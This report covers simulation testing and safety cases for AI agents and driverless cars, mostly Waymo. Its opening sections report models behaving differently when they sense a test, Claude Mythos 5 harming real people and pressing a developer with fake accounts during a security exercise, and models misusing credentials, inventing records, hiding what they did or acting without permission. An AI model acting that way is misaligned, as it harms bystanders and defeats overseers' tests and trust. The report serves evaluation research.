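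In all of these results, models behave better when they believe they are in a test. A more recent OpenAI study, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), found the opposite. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and matched the test cases with similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they stated that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

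This seems to have happened because many models recognised the test but misunderstood its purpose. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they guessed it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases and real cases only roughly, and six models is a small sample. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though their success rates in the test were inaccurate.

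A model may also behave worse because it treats its actions as having no real consequences. In a security exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

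Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief may therefore have been closer to an excuse than a mistake. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that attacks people whenever it can persuade itself that they are simulated is dangerous whether or not it is sincere.

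Newer models behaved better when tested, and the two organisations disagree about how to interpret this. XenoSpectrum describes the dispute as being over whether better training or greater awareness of the test caused the improvement. One way to investigate would be to change the models' awareness experimentally, as was done with o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Would more realistic tests solve the problem?

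In the GPT-5.2 results, a detector that flagged almost every traditional test rarely flagged simulated deployment, which suggests that realism helps a great deal. Anthropic has also begun to build scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. But Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of awareness are imperfect and that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

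OpenAI warns that an environment, including a deployment simulation, may seem real to one generation of models but artificial to the next. Even if the user's request is real, a simulated tool may return a result that contradicts an earlier one. A coding agent that makes hundreds of tool calls has many chances to notice such a contradiction.

The most dangerous opportunities, such as a chance to blackmail someone or disable its own monitoring, almost never come up when a model is in ordinary use, so testers have to stage them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK institute, describes staged tests in which models work as coding assistants in an AI lab and testers watch for sabotage of safety research. The opportunity itself can suggest to a model that it is being tested. For example, a model may reasonably doubt that an executive's secrets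 would appear in its inbox on the day it is due to be shut down.

That clue could be very strong. Suppose a certain opportunity arises in one of every 10 million real tasks, and a model performs a billion of them. It will meet the opportunity about 100 times in real use. If the developer also stages it 10,000 times, about 99% of all such opportunities will be tests. A model that knew these numbers would be right to suspect a test whenever the opportunity arose, even if the staged version were perfect.

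The test results could still be accurate despite that suspicion. If the model can't tell the staged cases from the real ones, it will be just as suspicious in the 100 real cases and should behave the same way in them. In the formula above, *r* would be the same in both settings, so the failure rates would match however high *r* was. To judge how misleading Mythos 5.2's test results are, someone would therefore have to compare the 96% figure with how often the model has the same suspicion in similar real situations. For the rarest opportunities, there may be no real cases to measure. Relying on a model to suspect a test everywhere is also dangerous because, as the Mythos 5 incident shows, it may then treat real people as part of the test.

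Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the real conversations where trouble is most likely, then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This would keep the realism of actual use, but it can't cover an opportunity that no earlier model had, such as access to a new kind of tool. For those cases, OpenAI uses other AI agents as auditors, which alter a task, watch how the model responds, and adjust their next attempt. OpenAI reports that these auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. As with adaptive stress testing, the success rate of such a search does not measure how often the model fails in real use.

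## How do simulation results enter a safety case?

A simulated test gives developers a list of runs and verdicts. In a safety case, they explain how that list supports the conclusion that the agent is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Carmakers, hospitals and AI developers have since adopted them.

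### What goes into one

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle around a hospital campus. Its safety case would have these parts:

- The claim is a statement that can be true or false: the shuttle hits a pedestrian in fewer than one of every 100,000 trips.
- The context limits the claim to one route, in dry daylight, at up to 15 miles per hour, with version 4.2 of the software.
- The evidence is what people observed, such as 600,000 simulated trips without a collision.
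- The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, such as that pedestrians will treat the shuttle much as they treat the present bus.
- A defeater is a reason to doubt any of the above. For instance, the simulated pedestrians may all look before they cross.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The smaller claims are easy to neglect. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI cyber risk in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without an argument connecting the evidence to that claim, a reader can't tell why a model that fails a set of hacking tests would be unable to help a hacker.

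### A worked argument

By the 3/*n* rule, 600,000 clean runs limit the shuttle's collision rate in simulation to 0.5 per 100,000 trips. The company claims a real rate below 1 per 100,000, so half of its allowance remains for anything the simulation got wrong. To get from the simulated rate to the real one, it needs five subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence for it | What goes wrong without that evidence |
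|---|---|---|
| The scenarios represent the campus | Counts of real traffic and pedestrians, and a check of new events against the scenario set | The clean runs cover only the situations someone thought of |
| The simulator is credible for this claim | Matched runs in simulation and on a track | A pass in simulation may be a collision in reality |
| The oracle is sound | Known collisions that the oracle has to find, and human review of some passed runs | Some of the "clean" runs may contain collisions |
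| The tested version is the deployed one | Records of the software, sensors and maps in each test and each vehicle | The results describe a different shuttle |
| Monitoring will reveal an error | Near-miss reports, alarm limits and a person with authority to stop the service | The shuttle may keep running on a false claim |

Suppose 2% of real trips pass roadworks, which no simulated scenario includes, and the shuttle hits someone on one in 1,000 of those trips. Roadworks alone would then cause two collisions per 100,000 trips, twice the claimed rate, even though no simulated run had a collision.

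If the oracle misses half of all collisions, perhaps because it ignores contact with the shuttle's rear corners, then 600,000 runs with no detected collisions can only bound the simulated collision rate at 1 per 100,000. That bound equals the whole allowance, so nothing is left for collisions that the simulator fails to reproduce.

The simulator's credibility is the hardest subclaim to support, because only matched real trips can put an upper bound on the rate of collisions it misses. After 3,000 such trips with no missed collision, that bound is 100 per 100,000 trips, or 100 times the claimed rate. The company could make a weaker claim, lower the shuttle's speed, or start with an attendant on board who can stop it. Without writing the argument down, the company might have announced 600,000 clean runs and missed this problem.

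The version subclaim is easy to support but also easy to break, for example by updating the software the night before launch.

Monitoring limits how long a false claim can go unnoticed, but collisions are too rare to reveal one quickly. If the shuttle makes 1,000 trips a day and is three times as dangerous as claimed, it still has a 5% chance of going 100 days without hitting anyone. The company would learn faster by tracking a more common event that the simulator also predicts, such as emergency stops. If the simulator predicted two stops per 1,000 trips and the real shuttle makes six, the company will see about 42 stops in the first week instead of 14.

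### Guidance for learned systems

Researchers at the University of York wrote two guides to building such arguments. AMLAS (2021) covers a single learned component, such as the shuttle's pedestrian detector, in six stages. Developers first establish what the detector does in the shuttle and which safety requirements it must meet. They turn those into requirements a network can satisfy, such as detecting a pedestrian at a certain distance in a certain share of images. They then justify the data, the training choices, the tests (on data the training team has not seen) and how they install the detector in the vehicle. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

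SACE (2022) covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. It adds subjects that a component guide can't cover, such as what the shuttle should do when rain puts it outside its operating domain. The two guides work well together when engineers can give the learned part its own requirement. That is harder for the two-aircraft controller, whose single network makes every decision. York researchers have since adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision.

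York also has an objective that requires simulations to represent the real world well enough for their use in the assurance process. University of York's *Using simulation* explains that a simulator for testing sensors must closely match the raw sensor data and the effects of the environment, but does not need a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. In the model car's tests, for example, the missing lidar errors mattered but the steering error did not.

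UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires developers of autonomous products to write a safety case and have someone independent assess it. It contains long lists of topics that the case must cover or give a reason for leaving out. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements, such as the shuttle's emergency stops, linked to particular claims. But it sets no maximum collision rate or minimum number of test miles. An assessor can use it to find that a developer forgot about roadworks, but not to decide whether one collision in 100,000 trips is acceptable.

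European aviation guidance puts more weight on how developers train the system. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define the operating domain, show that the training data cover it, and verify the trained model, first after training and again in the form that will run on the aircraft's computer. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. An agent trained by reward has no fixed set of training data to inspect, so an assessor of the two-aircraft controller would have to examine the simulator and the reward instead.

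### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published more about its release decisions than most developers of learned agents. According to Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023), its safety case covers hazards from the car's architecture, from its behaviour on the road and from the running of the service. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria for approving a new release, which also form the branches of the safety case:

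| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the resulting requirements |
| Cybersecurity | Whether staff have assessed and dealt with the known weaknesses |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its tests, and the risk from any that don't |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car responds to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver |
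| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| Rules of the road | How well it obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity assessment | Whether the tests cover situations that could seriously injure someone, and how the car does in them |
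| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have resolved reported bugs, rating each by its worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Whether each risk above "very low" has an approved plan and a deadline |
| Field safety | Whether staff are watching for new risks in service and can suspend it |

Simulation contributes to several measures used in a safety case. The predicted collision rate combines collisions and near-collisions from real driving with simulations of how events might have gone differently. Waymo can estimate compliance with traffic law from real trips or simulated deployments, in which new software drives through recorded journeys.

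Favarò and colleagues say no one can yet combine the risks from so many sources into one number, so Waymo's managers weigh the twelve results together. The owner of each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release with conditions, such as a cap on the fleet's mileage or a city-by-city introduction.

The managers set a target for each criterion before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to change the target after seeing the results. But Favarò and colleagues give no figures for the targets. They argue that industry and regulators first have to agree on which measures to use. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo examines, but can't tell from the criteria how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

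### Testing against a model driver

Collision avoidance testing reaches all of its verdicts in simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo used it before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Each of more than 13,000 scenarios begins with another road user doing something surprising, such as running a red light or jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. Waymo builds most scenarios from sensor recordings its staff make on a test track. It can then change the speeds or positions of the other road users to make a crash more likely.

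The oracle compares the car with a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". NIEON is never drunk or distracted, and it reacts after a delay that Waymo fitted to data from human drivers who were watching the road. The simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts whichever turns out best, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing the results. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

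Waymo divides the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the car must have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more collisions that are likely to injure someone seriously. "Likely" means at least a 10% chance for most pedestrians and cyclists, 5% for people in vehicles, and 1.5% for children on foot. Judging each group separately prevents good results with cars from hiding bad ones with pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues report that the car met the standard, but they don't give its scores.

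They do give enough detail to examine several of the five subclaims. To check coverage, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on drives in which a test driver had taken over. In 106 of them (25%), the situation was missing from the scenario set. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo then added scenarios to fill these gaps, but only a review of new drives could show how many gaps remained.

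To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track with the same software. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most runs, the simulated car also has to be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, so that the simulator doesn't overstate how well the car brakes. The real car must be able to hit its target, so Waymo uses soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. These tests therefore don't cover the 52% of scenarios in which the conflict is with another vehicle. Comparing totals can also hide mistakes, because the simulator could match the track's total with collisions in different scenarios.

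The results are at least repeatable. When Waymo ran the same software through the evaluation about ten times, the collision score for a group of scenarios rarely changed by more than 1.5% of the group's size.

The oracle leaves out some harm. If the car brakes hard to avoid a cyclist and another car hits it from behind, the test doesn't count that crash. People also have to interpret the scores. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. On inspection, the old software had been passing close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked early and hard. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and kept it, since the group still met the standard. That may well have been right, but an independent reviewer should look at such decisions, because developers will usually find it easier to explain away a bad score than a good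 one.

These tests can't support a claim like "collisions are rarer than X", because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur. They support the narrower claim that the car responds to certain surprises at least as well as an attentive human would. Claims about how often collisions happen have to rely on the predicted collision rate. Waymo's later software recalls show that a release can pass the review and still have faults.

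### The UN rules of June 2026

Car regulations have traditionally specified a test and a required result, such as a maximum stopping distance from a given speed. In June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which use a safety case approach. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Warwick engineer Siddartha Khastgir calls this approach a departure from traditional vehicle regulation.

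There are two sets of rules. The first, which UNECE (2026) lists as Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives the central principle as freedom from unreasonable risk, with driving at least as good as a competent and careful human's. Manufacturers have four main duties:

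- They must run a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, and auditors must examine it.
- They must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible.
- They must present a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence.
- They must monitor and report how the vehicles perform in service.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that each vehicle must record safety data and that manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and real-world trials. According to meeting records published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Authorities can still run their own tests, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone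 for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that they may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

On simulation, the draft requires manufacturers to understand their tools well enough for others to rely on the results and know their limits. A proposed amendment to the global version, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), would make them document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. UNECE's earlier guidelines on validating automated driving, from 2022, explain in more detail what makes a simulator credible. They divide credibility into five properties:

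| Property | Question for the hospital shuttle's simulator |
|---|---|
| Capability | What can it simulate, and what are the risks of relying on it? |
| Accuracy | How closely do its braking distances match those on the track? |
| Correctness | Are its code and data free of serious errors? |
| Usability | Do the people running it have the right training and procedures? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it suit this campus and this claim? |

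The 2022 guidelines don't set a single accuracy figure for every simulator. That is reasonable, because a steering error that doesn't matter in one test could change the result of another. But two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same simulator. UNECE has been drafting guidance to reduce such differences, with explanations and examples alongside the legal text. Its *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was due to go before a UNECE working party in September.

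### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, came to safety cases later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The same year, Anthropic published outlines of possible arguments and warned that a full case would need far more detail and could run to hundreds of pages.

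Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then worked out some examples, two of which depend heavily on simulated tests. The cyber template that Feakins and colleagues criticise is an inability argument, meaning that it uses a model's failure at hacking tasks chosen to stand in for real attacks as evidence that the model can't do serious harm. The main doubt is whether the testers brought out the model's full ability, since a user with better tools or more patience might get further.

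*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, by Korbak and colleagues (2025), assumes that an AI agent working inside a company might try to steal data. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, makes a model attempt the theft in a stand-in for the company's systems, while the developer measures how often the safeguards stop it. The developer then needs to show that the red team attacks at least as well as the real agent would, that the safeguards work as well in deployment as in the tests, and that its extrapolation from the tests is cautious. Because the red team tells the model to attack, the result depends much less on whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

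A case built on deployment simulation doesn't have that protection. It would need the shuttle's five subclaims, with past conversations as the scenarios, simulated tools as the simulator and a monitoring model as the oracle. It would also need a sixth subclaim, that the model doesn't behave better because it recognises the test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's new training guidelines tell developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which training has to stop.

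OpenAI released those guidelines on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not internal use or public release.

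In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. In research, where OpenAI is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on sealed environments and monitoring. It tests these environments by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet. As a model gains access to more systems, the safety argument has to depend more on the model's behaviour, so tests such as deployment simulation become more important.

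OpenAI does not appear to have published a completed safety case by early December, but it has shown that test results can stop a release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a report that OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was less honest about what it had done, and it took actions without asking permission.

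Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that most work on frontier AI has adopted only part of the safety case method. That work concentrates on whether a finished model passes its tests, whereas a traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. By this standard, a safety case for an AI model should also cover the choice of training data and rewards. OpenAI's September guidelines cover some of those choices, including manual checks of training data and penalties for models that exploit their test environments.

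### The Nimrod and the danger of paper safety

A safety case can also make people overconfident. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before, was supposed to identify such dangers.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case treated it as paperwork, having assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years. When the manufacturer, BAE Systems, handed over its part of the case, more than 40% of the hazards were still open and more than 30% had no classification. Feakins and colleagues use "paper safety" for documents like this, which people use to approve a decision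 without testing it.

The engineer Nancy Leveson wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to give less weight to evidence that it isn't. She recommended that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

This tendency can easily affect simulation results, because the developer chooses the scenarios, the simulator and the pass mark. Suppose the shuttle has three collisions in 600,000 runs. The company investigates each one, decides that no real pedestrian would have moved like that, and removes the runs as unrealistic. It may be right each time, since simulated pedestrians do make odd movements. But if nobody checks the passing runs as carefully for unrealistic behaviour, the final count will be biased. The company could reduce this bias by defining what counts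 as realistic before the test and applying that definition to every run.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for an AI model capable enough to be dangerous. Because commercial pressure to continue is strong, Westover expects reviewers to accept weak arguments, so that companies carry on as before with the reviewers' approval. Westover also objects to waiting until a particular model looks dangerous, because by then it may be too late to stop safely. The first objection directly challenges the safety-case method, and the answer to it depends on whether reviewers actually reject cases. The second concerns how fast AI should advance, so even an excellent safety case for one model would not answer it.

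### Recording doubts, outside review and measured confidence

Engineers can counter confirmation bias by recording doubts in the safety case itself. In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list the doubts about each claim, called defeaters, and then try to remove them with evidence. The shuttle's case would have an entry for "the scenarios contain no roadworks", which would stay open until someone added roadworks to the scenarios or closed the route during repairs. The air traffic twin's unfinished assurance case also identifies evidence that is still missing. However, engineers can't list a doubt that nobody thought of, and recording a problem achieves little if managers accept the case anyway, as they did with the Nimrod's many open hazards.

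Independent review can help with both weaknesses. At Waymo, the safety experts who write the case are separate from the people who own the test methods, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work for Waymo. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models, data and staff. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which is particularly useful because a developer is poorly placed to notice what its own tests leave out. Independent reviewers also need enough time and the authority to say no. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to check the work properly.

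A third approach is to put numbers on confidence. Suppose the shuttle company is 95% confident in each of its five subclaims. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If at most one subclaim can be false, the chance is 75%. To be at least 95% confident in all five together, however the subclaims are related, the company needs 99% confidence in each.

Such figures can look more precise than they are. NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that each one could give implausible results. Most of the inputs are expert judgements, and someone who wants a particular answer can adjust them. Rough numbers can still show where more work would help. If the company is only 60% confident that its simulator is credible, it can't be more than 60% confident that all five subclaims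 are true, however many simulated trips it runs.

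## What happened when agents tested in simulation were deployed?

Waymo's robotaxis have the fullest public deployment record of any agents tested at large scale in simulation. Waymo trains and tests its driving software in its own simulator and judges each release against the twelve criteria in its safety case. It must report crashes and safety defects in its deployed cars to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Outsiders can therefore compare the company's judgement that a release was safe enough with what the cars did on the road.

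### How often do the cars crash?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found almost the same reduction using crash reports and mileage from 2021 to 2024. It is an independent study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of the American car insurers.

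| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Areas | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | The same without Atlanta |
| Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injuries or deaths | 95% fewer | No estimate |
| Crashes a driver would report to the police | No estimate | 68% fewer |

Both comparisons are difficult because people don't report all their crashes, while Waymo has a strong legal reason to report its own. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) explains that Waymo builds its human benchmark from police reports and local mileage, then applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. It estimates that it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies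 about 185 instead of 1,026. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the companies' data. They read 736 crash reports from Waymo and its competitors and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They decided that only 22% would have been reported, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each judgement, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. Given the random error in a count of 64, the reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

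Crash rates relative to human drivers also varied widely between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, and think that beating it mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an alert person in a new car, which neither study tested. It matters less for deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries on today's roads. The cars also often travel empty between trips, so part of the reduction in injuries may come from having fewer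 people inside to hurt.

Deaths are still too rare for a comparison between Waymo and human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo does not yet publish a separate estimate for fatal crashes.

Both comparisons also leave out freeways, which matters more for what follows. Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, and its driverless cars did not use freeways during the years the IIHS researchers studied. None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result for city streets. But Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that such totals can serve as public relations and draw attention away from unusual cases, of which Waymo has had a series.

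### The car that thought it was in the way

A car that passed its simulated tests can fail on the road for three reasons. The tests may have omitted the situation, the simulator may have modelled it inaccurately, or the car may have behaved the same way in simulation and passed because its developers judged that behaviour acceptable or their test oracle didn't flag it. The first problem calls for new scenarios, the second for a better simulator, and the third for a stricter oracle.

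Waymo's filings for its school-bus, flooding and construction-zone recalls leave the field for the cause blank and don't mention simulation. Which of the three explanations applies is therefore unknown in every one of them, although some details narrow the possibilities. (A recall here means a software update or a restriction on where the cars drive, since Waymo owns them all.)

The best-documented fault involves school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's December 2025 filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes a feature meant to keep the company's cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had caused no known trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted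 other road users' intentions. After that update, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, calculate that it might be holding up the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way while the stop arm was still out.

Each part of this makes some sense alone, as the A320's landing rules did. A car shouldn't block a bus that wants to leave, and better predictions of other drivers are useful. The fault arose when an old rule used the new predictions. To catch it before release, a test would have needed a stopped bus, a car that was already yielding, and enough simulated time for the car to change its plan. It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo ran such a test.

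Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers traced the fault in October, when they analysed a rise in the number of cars passing buses, and the repair reached every car by 17 November. Police issued 12 citations in the meantime, and no car hit anyone. The filing covers 3,067 vehicles.

The August release may not explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six that the city's schools had recorded since May. Any that happened before the release must have had another cause.

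### Did the repair work?

Waymo said that its software update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the update.

A Waymo car still made a mistake after the repair, in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, the car was empty and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

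In this case, the software stopped properly and sent an assistant a sensible question, but then relied on the assistant's wrong answer. Testers would miss this fault in simulation unless they also simulated assistants who make mistakes. The public record doesn't show whether Waymo did this. A safety argument for the service has to cover the assistants as well as the driving software.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked and what had caused the incidents under review. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of those incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the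 summer, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation.

### Floods, cones and hand signals

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, so the mistake was in how it responded to the flood, not in detecting it. Perhaps the simulated tests had no deep water on fast roads, or the simulator let cars drive through it unharmed, or the tests counted slowing down as a pass. The report doesn't contain enough information to tell which explanation is right. Waymo lists bad weather among the conditions it simulates, but that doesn't show what its simulated floods were like.

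The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so Waymo did not blame a single update this time. It had no finished repair when it filed in May, so it narrowed the operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the restrictions had missed some of the danger.

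The freeway failures came in clusters. In April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that the car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights. When every car runs the same software, several can mishandle the same closure, so these 13 events are not independent pieces of evidence.

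In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the amended filing for the June recall, Waymo attributed the failures to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Even a crude simulator could reveal that a car enters construction zones it has recognised, but simulated cones that are too easy to detect could hide a perception problem. The filing doesn't list which tests the software had passed.

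Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Public freeway rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). But AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which describes the November filings, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November.

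On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and service, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* attributes the ban to two incidents. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction zone, and the next day a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. It also stopped its freeway service in other states, but said it would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

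Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. The one for closed freeway lanes had no final repair yet. By then Waymo had known about construction zones for seven months and had changed its software to handle them, so its simulator probably included some. More likely, the simulated zones differed from real ones in some important way, or the tests of the repair were too narrow. This is an inference, because public accounts of the filing don't include the cause.

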